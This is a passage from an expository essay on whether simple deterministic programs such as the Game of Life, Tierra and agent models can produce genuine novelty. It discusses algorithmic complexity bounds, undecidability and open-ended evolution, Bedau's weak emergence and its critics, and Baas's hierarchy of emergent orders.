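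A coarser description can make a system predictable again, though sometimes only by discarding most of the original description's content. Even a very coarse description can fail to do this. For example, whether a Game of Life pattern eventually dies out is a yes-or-no question, but it is undecidable.

### How complex can the output become?

The algorithmic complexity of an object, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. Most strings have no such program. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of *n* bits can be compressed by more than ten bits. The choice of programming language changes *K* by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. Aaronson, Carroll and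 Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, note that no program can compute *K* in general, though the size of a compressed file often gives a reasonable estimate.

Suppose a deterministic program has run for *t* steps. One way to describe its state is to write a program that contains the rules, the starting state and the number *t*, applies the rules *t* times and prints the result. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so

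*K*(state after *t* steps) ≤ *K*(rules) + *K*(start) + *K*(*t*) + *c*.

The constant *c* is the length of the few instructions that apply the rules and count the steps, and it doesn't depend on *t*. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) give this bound with an extra term for the environment in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*.

The time term contributes little. Suppose the rules and starting state together need 1,000 bits, and the program runs for a billion steps. A billion has 30 binary digits. The description must also mark where the number ends, and a standard code does this by first stating how many digits there are. The number 30 has five binary digits, so the code consists of five ones, a zero, the five digits of 30 and then the 30 digits of a billion, 41 bits in all. The state after a billion steps therefore has a complexity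 of at most 1,041 bits plus the constant. For a billion billion steps, the limit would be 1,073 bits plus the same constant.

The state may be enormous. After a billion ticks, Gosper's gun has more than 160 million live squares, but a few hundred bits are still enough to describe the whole pattern.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction for systems that never repeat a state. Given the rules, the starting state and the present state, a program can rerun the system until the present state appears and count the steps, *t*. The present state's complexity therefore stays within a constant of *K*(*t*). This complexity grows without limit, but only because the state encodes the number of steps elapsed.

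*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), which extends irreducibility to living and autonomous systems, conflicts with this bound. One step in its proofs is that each time step adds a constant amount of incompressible information to the description of a deterministic system's history. But the program that applies the rules *t* times can print every state on the way, so the history obeys the same bound as the final state. Later states need only slightly longer descriptions, though they may take longer to compute.

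A part of the grid can be more complex than the whole, just as a program that lists every possible string has a simple output with complicated strings in it. But the rules, the start, *t*, two coordinates and two side lengths are enough to describe a rectangular part of a Life grid at tick *t*. Influence spreads by at most one square per tick, so none of the coordinates or side lengths needs many more binary digits than *t* does. A part whose complexity exceeded that of the rules and start by 1,000 bits therefore could not appear before about tick 10⁵⁰. In a closed deterministic world, then, intricate designs that the start doesn't contain in some compressed form are possible in principle but out of reach in practice.

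### What random input changes

The derivation breaks down if the program reads truly random bits, because running the rules again would give a different result. The description must then include every random bit the program used, and each one raises the bound by one bit. If the program above tosses a real coin at every step, its bound after a billion steps rises from about a thousand bits to about a billion. If it also stores the results, its actual complexity will almost certainly be close to the bound, since the chance that a string of tosses can be shortened by more than 20 bits is under one in a million. Pseudo-random numbers don't raise the bound, because the formula and its seed are part of the rules and the starting state.

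In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish tested whether the source of randomness matters in practice. He ran Tierra, Ray's system of self-copying programs, with its usual pseudo-random generator and again with HAVEGE, which draws on unpredictable events inside the computer. Each run lasted ten billion instructions, and between runs he varied how much processor time longer organisms received. He measured an organism's complexity roughly by counting the instructions that affected its behaviour. The most complex organism appeared with HAVEGE and had nearly twice the complexity of the ancestor. But Standish thought the difference between the generators was unlikely to be statistically significant, and neither kind of run showed open-ended growth.

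The result is less surprising given the sizes involved. Tierra's ancestor has 80 instructions, each one of 32 kinds, so it takes at most 400 bits to write out. The software that defines Tierra's world is far longer. Tierra's organisms were far below the limit that pseudo-random numbers impose, so removing it could hardly have made much difference, and something else must have limited them.

### Logical depth and sophistication

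Algorithmic complexity, *K*, is a poor measure of what people find interesting, since random sequences, such as coin tosses, score highest. An output whose *K* is limited to a low value might therefore still have a good deal of structure. Aaronson and colleagues compare several measures intended to capture such structure.

The shortest description of an object can be split into a pattern and random details. The pattern is a set that contains the object, and the details pick the object out of that set. Sophistication, which goes back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the pattern. If somebody fills a ten-by-ten patch by tossing coins, the set is "all ten-by-ten patches", which takes few bits to describe, and the details take the other 100 bits. The patch therefore has a sophistication close to zero.

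The physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as the time its shortest program takes to produce it. A more robust version uses the least time that any nearly shortest program takes. A million ones and a million coin tosses are both shallow, because their shortest programs do little more than print them. The result of a long calculation with no shortcut is deep. If irreducible systems exist, their later states are deep in this way. The glider gun's pattern after a billion ticks is not deep, because a short program can place the gliders directly.

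| A million bits of output | Algorithmic complexity | Sophistication | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | Low | Low | Low |
| Coin tosses | About a million bits | Low | Low |
| End of a long run of simple rules, with no shortcut | Low | Low | High |

The last row shows the best that a short fixed program can do. The output's sophistication can't exceed its algorithmic complexity by more than a constant, so the log *t* bound limits both. Aaronson and colleagues show that a short program with random input will also, with overwhelming probability, produce output of low sophistication, because the set of its roughly equally likely outputs is easy to describe. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but the only known way to make them is an artificial construction related to the proof about D.

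Depth isn't a perfect guide to visible structure either, because Life can produce an elaborate-looking pattern in a short time. For their experiments, Aaronson and colleagues chose a more practical measure, the complexity of the state after blurring has removed random detail. In their simulation of cream mixing into coffee, this measure never became large when the particles didn't interact. When the particles did interact, it rose as tendrils of cream formed, reached a maximum comparable to the width of the cup, and fell again as the mixture became uniform. Their evidence for this rise and fall was numerical, and they left the proof as an open problem.

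### Open-ended evolution and undecidability

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues ask what it would take for structure, not just complexity, to keep growing. In their basic definition, a program shows open-ended evolution if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. If complexity means *K*, this definition is too weak, since even a program that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on satisfies it.

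Their stronger definition also requires that any drops in complexity grow more slowly than the complexity itself. They also use measures that give random strings a low score: sophistication; coarse sophistication, a variant that is less sensitive to small changes in what counts as a nearly shortest description; and a version of logical depth that measures running time on a very slowly rising scale.

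Their model of adaptation is equally abstract. A system is adapted to an environment if a program of at most ε bits can produce a description of the environment from the system's state. For example, the state of an organism on a grid, together with simple rules of behaviour, might yield the coordinates of its food. To show that adaptation can be unpredictable, they construct a system that becomes adapted if and only if a chosen Turing machine halts. A general method for predicting when systems adapt would therefore solve the halting problem.

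The main theorem concerns a system that becomes adapted infinitely many times. If the sequence of adapted states shows open-ended evolution in the strong sense, no program can list the times at which they occur. Such a program would give every adapted state a short description: find the *i*-th time on the list, then run the system up to that time. The pattern in this description is the same size for every *i*, and the rest is *i* itself. When *i* looks random, it counts as detail, so the state's sophistication is low. This happens for infinitely many *i*, so sophistication keeps falling back, which contradicts the definition.

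The paper concludes that open-ended evolution in the strong sense requires undecidability. It does not show that undecidability is sufficient, and many undecidable systems may never evolve anything. The theorem also implies that the full series of a program's states never shows strong open-ended evolution, because every program can list its own steps, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Considering only adapted states doesn't obviously help. If the environment is also computable, a search can try all programs of up to ε bits on one state after another, giving each attempt more and more time. The search eventually finds every time at which the state is adapted, and keeping only finds later than the previous one produces an endless list. The theorem then excludes strong open-ended evolution for the adapted states as a whole. It could be possible only if something in the environment, or in the choice of which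 adapted states to count, were uncomputable.

The one example that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues offer fits this reading. It is a version of a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in which programs evolve to output ever larger numbers. Running it would require a solution to the halting problem, and they themselves call it non-computable. They compare the biosphere to a huge parallel computer that keeps approximating solutions to the problem of adaptation, with survival as the test.

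How much the theorem counts against artificial life depends on how complexity is measured. The paper conjectures that the theorem holds for every adequate measure, but acknowledges a difficulty with Bennett's original logical depth. Bennett described an algorithm that produces strings of any chosen depth, which suggests that a fixed program could keep making deeper objects. The paper suggests that this growth may not be steady, and leaves the question open. So a program may be able to accumulate ever more computational work in its output, though it can't accumulate an ever larger pattern, as measured by sophistication.

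### A small world with changing rules

All these results assume unlimited space. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) studied small finite systems and let the rules change. They split a system into an "organism" and an "environment", each a ring of black and white cells. An isolated organism of width *w* under a fixed rule must repeat within 2*ʷ* steps. They call an organism's evolution unbounded if its states or its rules go more than 2*ʷ* steps without repeating, and innovative if no fixed rule among the 256 could produce its sequence of states. They count evolution as open-ended only if it is both unbounded and innovative.

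They compared three ways of changing the organism's rule at each step.

- **Organism and environment together.** The program compares how often each group of three colours occurs in the organism and in the environment. Wherever a group in the organism is at least as frequent, the program reverses the corresponding entry in the organism's rule. In one example this turns Rule 30 into Rule 62.
- **Environment alone.** The environment has eight cells, and their colours directly spell out the organism's next rule.
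- **Chance.** Each of the eight entries in the rule has a 50% probability of being reversed.

The percentages of sampled runs that met both conditions were as follows.

| Width of organism | Organism and environment, equal widths | Organism and environment, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
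| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

Isolated organisms scored zero, as the definitions require. The two methods that did not use the organism's own state scored well at small widths, but their scores then fell sharply, and Adams and colleagues found no cases for them at width 8. When the rule also depended on the organism, a larger environment produced more cases, and scores fell more slowly as width increased. They conclude that, of the three methods, only the one with this kind of feedback, which many biologists regard as a hallmark of life, scales. Five widths, the largest seven cells, are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and even the best column falls from 28% to 5%.

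The innovation condition was also easy to meet. More than 99% of runs met it under the second and third methods. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that fewer would do so if they compared organisms with all fixed rules, including those with larger neighbourhoods.

Unless chance enters, the whole system is still a fixed program. An organism and an environment of seven cells each, plus the eight entries of the current rule, have 2²² joint states, so the system must repeat within about four million steps. The organism can only go longer without repeating than the 128 steps it could manage alone. An observer who watches only the organism sees its rules change, but one who also records the environment and knows how the rules are updated sees nothing that the program's author didn't specify. In the terms of Cariani's test, the novelty depends on leaving the environment out of the model.

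Changing rules can nevertheless add much computing power. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (2026) reports that cycling through simple rules in a fixed order is enough for universality. Because the order is fixed, one rule could produce the same behaviour if every cell had a small clock to track the position in the cycle. Some questions about such a system are undecidable, as they are for a universal Turing machine, but its complexity can still grow no faster than log *t*.

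## Does weak emergence count as genuine novelty?

Bedau accepts that a program's rules and starting state determine everything in its run, but argues that emergence can still exist. He starts from two vague ideas associated with the word: emergent things consist of and arise from underlying processes, yet they also seem autonomous from those processes. Together these ideas can look like getting something from nothing, so he sets out to define a kind of emergence that satisfies both without mystery.

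### The definition

Weak emergence is defined for a system *S* with many parts, where the parts have microstates, the whole has macrostates, and a rule *D*, the microdynamic, governs how the microstates change over time. A macrostate *P* of *S* is weakly emergent if and only if *P* can be derived from *D* and the external conditions of *S*, "but only by simulation".

In the Game of Life, the microdynamic is Conway's rule. Like most microdynamics, it is local, so what happens to a part depends only on the parts near it.

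External conditions are whatever affects the microstates from outside the system. A closed system with a deterministic rule has only one external condition, its starting state. If parts can enter or leave, the external conditions include every arrival and departure. If the rule involves chance, they include the result of every chance event. The definition covers programs that use random numbers, because anyone with a list of the numbers could work out each microstate in turn.

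To derive a macrostate by simulation, one applies the microdynamic repeatedly, adding external conditions as they arise, and checks at each step whether the macrostate is present. This works for every macrostate, since a macrostate consists entirely of microstates. The word "only" in the definition restricts it by excluding any macrostate that could also be derived by a shortcut, such as a formula.

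In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau gives two rules for Life's grid under which nothing is weakly emergent. Under "All Life", every square is alive at the next tick, whatever happened before. Under "Spreading Life", a dead square comes alive if at least one neighbour is alive, and live squares never die. A single live square grows into a solid block 2*t* + 1 squares wide after *t* ticks, so anyone can describe the grid at tick one million without running the rule. Both systems are as deterministic as Life and, like Life, consist only of squares. They lack weak emergence because their later states can be predicted without simulating each step.

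### Five squares that take 1,103 ticks to settle

Bedau's main example is a Life pattern called the R-pentomino. Here are its first few ticks:

```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3
. . . .   . . . .   . . # .   . # # .
. . # #   . # # #   . # # .   . # # #
. # # .   . # . .   # . . #   # . . #
. . # .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # .
```

A glider gun grows for ever, in the sense that its number of live squares eventually passes every limit, and the R-pentomino might too if it kept releasing gliders. After 100 ticks the R-pentomino has become a scatter of small stable objects, one glider and some clusters that are still changing. After 150 ticks it has released a second glider and is still spreading irregularly. It settles down after 1,103 ticks, and the debris just fits into a region of 51 by 109 squares. Six gliders have escaped by then and travel on for ever, but they add no more live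 squares. People learned this by running the rule, and Bedau knows of no other way to find out.

Bedau admits that he cannot prove there is no shortcut for predicting the R-pentomino's behaviour. Whether one exists is a mathematical question, so his claim could turn out to be false, but he thinks experience with Life supports it well enough. The claim also shouldn't be read too literally, because a two-tick table, like the one for the 256 simple rules, would let a computer cover the 1,103 ticks in 552 larger steps. Bedau's later wording allows for this, since it rules out only computations that are "essentially simpler" than the process itself.

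Simulation alone cannot show that growth won't start again, however long a computer runs the pattern. It also takes a little reasoning to recognise that the remaining objects are stable and that the gliders have nothing left to hit. Simulation is still an indispensable part of the derivation, and the definition of weak emergence seems to require only that.

Bedau's second example is the question of whether a starting pattern will produce a glider within, say, 100 ticks. This is easy to rule out for a few patterns, such as a grid with one half alive and the other half dead. For a random pattern, one generally has to run it. But anyone who runs many random patterns finds that most produce a glider, and can measure the proportion. The result is a simple statistical law about Life, discovered by observation, much as a biologist might discover one about animals.

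### Mutation rates that evolve

Bedau also describes a model by Norman Packard in which simple creatures, or agents, evolve on a grid where resources arrive at a constant rate. Each agent's genes determine how it moves in response to what it senses nearby. Agents that find enough resources survive and reproduce, and their offspring's genes sometimes mutate. The program contains no measure of how good a strategy is, and the best strategy keeps changing because the agents eat the resources and get in one another's way.

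In early experiments, Bedau and a colleague fixed the mutation rate for a whole run. They found a transition between rates of about 0.001 and 0.01. Well below it, the population tended to freeze on one strategy, and well above it, the gene pool was a changing jumble of unrelated strategies. Populations gathered resources best at rates around the lower edge of the transition. Bedau argues that evolution needs both memory, to keep strategies that work, and innovation, to find new ones, and that rates near the transition balance the two.

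To test this, Bedau and another colleague gave each agent an extra gene that set its own mutation rate. The rates drifted without direction in control runs, where selection did not act on this gene, but fell when it did. In a typical run with selection, they were fairly high for the first 20,000 steps, dropped over the next 20,000, and then clustered between 0.001 and 0.01. Uneaten resources decreased at the same time, so the population was getting better at finding them.

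The researchers then disturbed a settled run by randomly scrambling the sensorimotor genes of every living agent at step 333,333, which wiped out everything the population had learned. Uneaten resources rose sharply and the average mutation rate jumped. By the time the mutation rate peaked, the agents were already much better at finding food. Uneaten resources and the mutation rate then returned to their earlier levels.

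No line of the program makes mutation rates rise after a disaster. However, the designers did supply the mutation-rate gene, so by Cariani's standard the result is combinatoric novelty. They had also predicted the result from their theory about memory and innovation and from earlier runs. This is consistent with the definition of weak emergence, because a forecast based on past observations is not a derivation from the rules, but it shows that a weakly emergent result need not be surprising. Bedau's evidence that no derivation exists is again informal. He argues that the agents' interactions are so complex that no known method can work out their combined effect without running the program.

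### Strong emergence and Bedau's concession

In strong emergence, a whole has causal powers that cannot be traced to its parts and their interactions. Bedau's example is the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's 1994 view that an emergent property directly influences the behaviour of the parts beneath it. In his later paper, Bedau places weak emergence between strong emergence and a much broader idea.

| Kind of emergence | What it requires | Example |
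|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have | A circle has a shape, but its points have none |
| Weak | The property also follows from the parts, but only by simulation | The R-pentomino stops growing |
| Strong | The whole has causal powers that its parts cannot account for | Some philosophers suggest conscious experience |

Bedau accepts that strong emergence is logically possible but calls it "uncomfortably like magic", because nobody can say where the extra powers would come from. He also objects that scientists don't use the concept. He found that philosophers who cited scientific support kept returning to the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old at the time.

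Weak emergence adds no new causal powers. A glider gun in Bedau's later paper releases a glider every 46 ticks, so one square in the gliders' path is repeatedly alive for 4 ticks and then dead for 42. Bedau says the gun causes this pattern, which makes it a case of "downward causation", where a whole affects a small part of the world. But the gun is just its squares, each following Conway's rule, so it is not a separate cause that competes with them.

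Bedau accepts that weakly emergent states are predictable in principle, because anyone who has the rule and all the external conditions can run the system and see what happens. He differs from earlier philosophers such as C. D. Broad, who in 1925 required emergent properties to be unpredictable even from complete knowledge of the parts. Bedau says he keeps the spirit of that view, since the only way to "predict" how the R-pentomino develops is to watch it happen.

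Symons (2018), in *Brute Facts about Emergence*, describes the stricter standard that weak emergence fails to meet. Emergentists in the older tradition call a property genuinely novel only if what came before does not fully explain it. Some of its features must then be brute facts, with no explanation at all. Nothing in the run of a program is a brute fact, so Bedau and the defenders of the fixed-rules argument agree that programs never produce novelty in this sense.

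"Predictable in principle" may be too demanding a standard. *The problem of what exists* argues that Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that calculates the future from complete knowledge of the present, would be limited to the computing power of the real universe. If no physical process could ever complete a calculation, its result may not be predictable even in principle, which might leave room for strong emergence in nature. The argument does not support strong emergence in artificial life, because the computer running a program has already calculated every state the program reaches, so the universe had enough computing power to do it.

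### Does "only by simulation" describe the system or our limits?

A critic might say that needing a simulation is just a fact about us. *Varieties of Emergence* defines weak emergence in roughly that way, as high-level truths that are unexpected given the low-level principles, and what is unexpected may differ from person to person.

Bedau insists that his own definition is different because it concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them. If someone discovered a shortcut for predicting the R-pentomino's fate, that fate would turn out never to have been weakly emergent. He also imagines a supercalculator that works many orders of magnitude faster than any person. Its answer would seem instant to us, but it would still go through the ticks one by one.

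In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain defends this reading with a comparison from the philosopher Baker. Mathematicians define an irrational number as one that cannot be expressed as a ratio of two whole numbers. The definition mentions what can be expressed, but it describes the number, not anyone's skill at arithmetic. In the same way, "derivable only by simulation" can describe a system. Berenstain adds that when a proof sets a limit for every possible observer, we usually take the limit to be a fact about the subject matter. Cantor's proof that the whole numbers cannot be paired one-to-one with the real numbers is an example.

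This shows that the definition can be objective, but not that the patterns it covers are autonomous. Jessica Wilson, whom Berenstain is answering, objects that weak emergence is compatible with complete reduction. The grid is still only squares, and it's unclear why the difficulty of a calculation should make the larger patterns real in their own right. The comparison with irrational numbers doesn't help, since nobody thinks that being irrational makes a number independent of arithmetic.

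Bedau acknowledges that whether a property is weakly emergent can also depend on how the system is divided into parts, though he regards this as mostly an abstract possibility. Abrahão and Zenil argue that weak emergence is equivalent to a kind of emergence they define as observer-dependent, and that Bedau's claim that it doesn't depend on the observer holds only if one restricts the formal theories an observer may use. For example, an observer whose theory already includes the statement that the R-pentomino settles can derive that result in one line. The restriction seems reasonable, because a useful theory shouldn't contain the answer to the question, but Bedau's definition doesn't state it.

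### Huneman's ontological reading

Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, makes a more detailed case that the limit lies in the system. He thinks definitions of emergence based on wholes and parts count too much as emergent, because nearly every property of a whole except its mass depends on how its parts are arranged. A definition based on computation distinguishes some processes from others in a way that does not depend on what anybody knows.

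Huneman's main evidence is a theorem by Sam Buss, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. It concerns a system of many small machines, each with the same few possible states. At every step they all receive the same signal, 0 or 1, and change state in response. A global rule sets the next signal according to how many machines are in each state. If the rule treats all the states alike, for example sending 0 when they are equally common and 1 otherwise, a computer can predict the system's future efficiently. If the rule singles out particular states, prediction can be PSPACE-complete, which in practice means there seems to be no better method than simulation. Huneman concludes that even a being with unlimited cognitive abilities would find a real difference between the two kinds of system.

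If standard assumptions about computational difficulty are true, the theorem establishes that some fully determined systems are much harder to predict than others. But it applies to families of prediction problems, and a particular machine in a hard family may still have a future that is easy to predict. The theorem therefore cannot show by itself that a given macrostate is weakly emergent.

Huneman also answers an objection by Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations of societies. Against the claim that no description of a single bee could explain the hive, Epstein argues that a good description of a bee includes its rules for dealing with other bees, and that if you put enough correctly described bees together you get the hive. So either nothing in a simulation is emergent, because everything follows from the rules, or everything is. Huneman replies that "follows from the rules" has two meanings.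 In the first, the final state is what results when all the agents act, which is true of every simulation. In the second, one can deduce the final state from earlier states of the whole system without going through what the agents do in between. Only some simulations allow this, and the others are emergent.

Epstein's dilemma is similar to the fixed-rules argument, and the reply works equally well against both if the question is whether emergence is trivial. The reply does not address Cariani's demand for new primitives.

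### Predictions that are good enough

In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) accepts computational irreducibility for the sake of argument, and argues that it would rule out only predictions that cover all cases at once, extend over unlimited time, or are perfectly precise.

One of his examples concerns bacteria that divide in two every generation and never die. A program could find the size of the population by adding new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for *n* generations. A better program doubles the total once per generation, and a third also doubles it but wastes effort each time. The third program is eventually far faster than the first, but it is slower for fewer than ten generations. Measures of how running time grows describe only the long run, so a process that is the best possible by such a measure may still be slower than another program over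 any stretch of time that people care about.

The precision of a prediction also matters. Scientists grade predictions on a scale, and even the best are never perfect. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain and is right 60% of the time scores better than one who is right equally often but claims to be 90% sure. Computer scientists often find fast approximate answers to problems whose exact solution would take longer than the age of the universe. Grouping cells into larger blocks, as Israeli and Goldenfeld did, also gives an approximate answer.

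Tabatabaei Ghomi poses a dilemma for Bedau. If emergence means that nobody can predict a system perfectly without running it, then every physical system is emergent, since nobody predicts any of them perfectly. If it means that nobody can predict the system well enough, then irreducibility no longer guarantees emergence, and what counts as "well enough" depends on who is asking. Bedau had moved towards the first option in 2008, when he wrote that simulation is required for an accurate and complete derivation.

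The dilemma is less serious for programs than for hurricanes and brains. In Life, exact prediction is often possible without simulation. We can calculate where a lone glider will be in a million ticks, and we know that a two-by-two block will stay the same, but nobody has a similar method for the R-pentomino. So the strict definition does not make everything in Life emergent. But the other half of the criticism still applies, because a new level of organisation is a coarse feature of a run. If a rough description can predict that gliders will appear, it matters little that predicting the exact state of every cell requires simulation.

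Bedau thinks emergence can come in degrees, and *Emergence in artificial life* (2021) suggests comparing systems as "more" or "less" emergent. Paul Hovda tried to measure the degree by the amount of computation needed to derive a result, but he found that this amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as one step, both of which the researcher chooses. For example, a larger table that covers two ticks per step reduces the R-pentomino's 1,103 ticks to 552 steps, but it doesn't make the pattern half as emergent.

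### Random and arbitrary states

Many uninteresting things also count as emergent under this definition. Life has endless arbitrary macrostates that nobody can derive without running it, such as whether a particular square will be alive at tick 917. Bedau mentions O'Connor's example of a knife's ability to slice bread, which may well be weakly emergent relative to the knife's molecules. He accepts this result, writing that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception" and that the scientist's job is to find the interesting cases.

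That answer is consistent, but it weakens the reply to the fixed-rules argument. If a meaningless fact about one square is weakly emergent, then weak emergence alone can't be the novelty people hoped to find in artificial life.

Berenstain proposes that a weakly emergent macrostate must also be algorithmically compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of all its squares. This condition would exclude random states, which have no such description, but it excludes very little in a closed program. Bedau describes a variant called 2-2 Life, in which a dead square comes alive, and a live one survives, only if exactly two neighbours are alive. Almost any starting pattern grows into a churning, random-looking "slime". One of his examples starts with 30 live squares in a ten-by-ten patch and runs for 50 ticks, by which time the slime may cover up to 110 by 110 squares,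 or 12,100. Yet the rule, the 100 bits of the starting patch and the number 50 describe it completely, so it is highly compressible even though it looks like noise. Berenstain's condition excludes only randomness that came from outside, in a large random starting state or a stream of random numbers.

Berenstain also adopts a requirement from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross that a real pattern must allow people to predict cases they have not yet observed. This requirement rules out more, since a random-looking arrangement of squares usually gives no basis for prediction.

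Huneman applies the word "emergent" first to processes, and only secondarily to the states they produce. He considers a row of cells that alternate between black and white and swap colours at every step. Its state at any time is obvious, so it isn't emergent. But the same pattern can be emergent when it appears at the end of a simulation of how social norms spread, because nobody could have deduced it without running the simulation. To separate interesting processes from noise, Huneman relies on filters by James Crutchfield, James Hanson and others that remove the regular background of a cellular automaton. What remains often looks like particles that move and collide. Under some rules, such as Rule 22 from a random start, the filter finds no background to remove and the process appears chaotic. The method screens out many random processes, though not necessarily all.

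### Patterns that survive changes in the details

Bedau's later paper offers his own way to pick out the cases that matter. He compares two Life patterns that each emit a stream of six evenly spaced gliders. One is a messy heap of debris that happens to emit them, and the only explanation is the history of each square. The other contains a glider gun, which explains the stream and also implies that more gliders will follow and that quite different arrangements of squares would have produced the same stream if they were also guns.

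The claim about guns is nearly true by definition, because a gun is whatever emits gliders regularly. The traffic jam example is better. After a transit strike, traffic passes a critical density and everybody is late for work. One could explain this by tracing every car, but that would miss that everybody would have been late even with different cars on the road. Traffic density can be measured without knowing whether there is a jam, so explaining the lateness by density isn't circular.

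Bedau calls such cases robust. He argues that when many different microstates would lead to the same regularity, the regularity belongs to the world and not just to our way of describing it, so the autonomy of the larger pattern is ontological. Ordinary weak emergence, like that of the messy heap, is autonomous only in the epistemological sense that we need the simulation.

This is his best answer to Wilson, but it relies on something other than the original definition. The traffic jam is robust because it survives changes in the details, and such outcomes are often easy to forecast. In Life, the most reliable larger objects are also the ones whose behaviour can be predicted by a shortcut. Once someone has run a lone glider for four ticks, or a gun through one full cycle, simple arithmetic gives its whole future. So the future of the glider, the standard example of a higher level, is not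 weakly emergent, while the R-pentomino's messy history is weakly emergent but introduces no obvious new level. Finding out whether a given start will produce gliders or guns at all usually does require simulation.

Huneman's later *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution* (2012) accepts that a fully determined system can be objectively unpredictable in its details and still predictable at the emergent level. On that account, the interesting cases need both a hard calculation at the lower level and a regularity at the emergent level, and the regularity makes them levels of organisation.

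### What a simulation can settle

Symons's *Computational Models of Emergent Properties* (2008) argues that computer models shed no light on the metaphysics of emergence, though they may explain particular cases. One reason it gives, quoted by Berenstain, is that cellular automata usually provide qualitative analogies to natural systems, and people judge them by how well they imitate familiar behaviour.

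This limits what we can conclude about minds or organisms from Life. We can learn about real traffic from a jam in a simulated road network only as far as the model resembles real traffic. The objection is weaker when the subject is the program itself, because the run is then the thing being studied. The R-pentomino really does take 1,103 ticks to stabilise, and Packard's agents really do recover.

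Further runs would not settle whether these results are genuinely new, because Cariani and Bedau could agree on the state of every square at every step and still disagree about that. Cariani would point out that the observer never needed a category beyond live and dead squares, while Bedau would point out that nobody could have derived the outcome without running the program.

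## How many levels have simulations built from simple parts?

No simulation run can settle the dispute between Cariani and Bedau, but simulations can address the narrower question of how many levels simple parts will build when nobody arranges them. People have made logic gates and computers out of gliders, but they placed every gun and eater by hand. Atoms formed molecules, and eventually cells and organisms, without that help.

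Artificial-life researchers call a system a dynamical hierarchy when its parts form larger structures, which interact to form still larger ones. In *Dynamical Hierarchies*, Lenaerts, Chu and Watson trace the subject to a list of fourteen open problems that Bedau and others drew up for the field, and remark that simulations with more than one emergent level are rare. In 2001 and 2002, several researchers argued about whether one simulation had reached a third level, and whether it had needed complicated parts to do so.

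### Baas's orders of emergence

The argument relied on a definition by the mathematician Nils Baas. The basic structures of a system have order 1. When they interact they may form structures of order 2, which may form structures of order 3, and so on. Each order comes with an observation mechanism, a procedure that examines a structure and lists its properties. In the version that Hodjat and Amamiya, in *The Self-Organizing Symbiotic Agent*, restate, a property *P* is emergent at order *N* if

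*P* ∈ Obs*ᴺ*(*Sᴺ*) and *P* ∉ Obs*ᴺ*(*Sᴺ*⁻¹).

Here *Sᴺ* is a structure of order *N*, *Sᴺ*⁻¹ is any structure one order lower, and Obs*ᴺ* is the observation mechanism for order *N*. The formula means that the mechanism detects *P* in *Sᴺ* but not in any *Sᴺ*⁻¹. In Life, a mechanism for detecting direction of travel detects one in a glider but not in a single live square, so having a direction of travel is emergent at order 2. A logic gate has a truth table but a glider does not, so having a truth table is emergent at order 3.

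It matters that the same mechanism examines both the whole and the parts. Rasmussen and Barrett (1995), in *Elements of a Theory of Simulation*, gave a slightly different condition, in which one mechanism inspects the parts and another the whole. A property can then count as emergent simply because the instrument changed. If the first mechanism records only colour and the second records weight, the weight of a sandheap counts as emergent, although every grain has a weight.

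Rasmussen and Barrett give two examples of order-2 structures: a chain molecule in a liquid, which has an elasticity, and a traffic jam, which has a lifetime. Both structures also restrict their parts, since a link cannot drift away from its chain and a car cannot drive through the jam. But the definition doesn't require a structure to affect its parts. The joint distribution of heads and tails for two tossed coins is also emergent, and it has no influence on either coin.

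### The claim that higher levels need more complex parts

In *Generation of Higher Order Emergent Structures*, Baas, Olesen and Rasmussen reported that order 2 is fairly easy to get in a simulation and that the difficulty begins at order 3. Rasmussen and Barrett had already asked how complex the parts must be to generate an emergent property of a given order. In 2001 Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baas and three colleagues proposed an answer, which they called an ansatz, or working assumption. It holds that within any one simulation framework, structures of higher order require more complex parts. They were arguing against what they called the "complex systems dogma", the belief that simple rules are enough.

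The words "within any one simulation framework" are essential because Life is universal, so its two-state squares can run any simulation that Rasmussen and colleagues might write. They accept that simple parts can reproduce any computable behaviour, and doubt only that such a model would explain much. A Life pattern running their program would consist mostly of machinery for storing and moving data, and an observer would need to know how the simulated particles were encoded to find them.

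They also left open whether parts of some particular complexity could generate every order. In an earlier summary that Hodjat and Amamiya quote, Rasmussen's group wrote that they did not know whether such a level of complexity existed, but would like to believe it did.

Their evidence came from a model of micelles, the clusters that soap molecules form in water. Each molecule has a head that attracts water and a tail that avoids it, so the tails gather on the inside and the heads on the outside. *Self-Reproduction of Dynamical Hierarchies in Chemical Systems* (Mayer and Rasmussen, 1998) describes an early version of the model, an artificial chemistry in which simulated particles react or bond by stated rules on a flat grid. Single units, or monomers, have order 1. They join into chains, or polymers, of order 2, and the chains gather into micelles of order 3.

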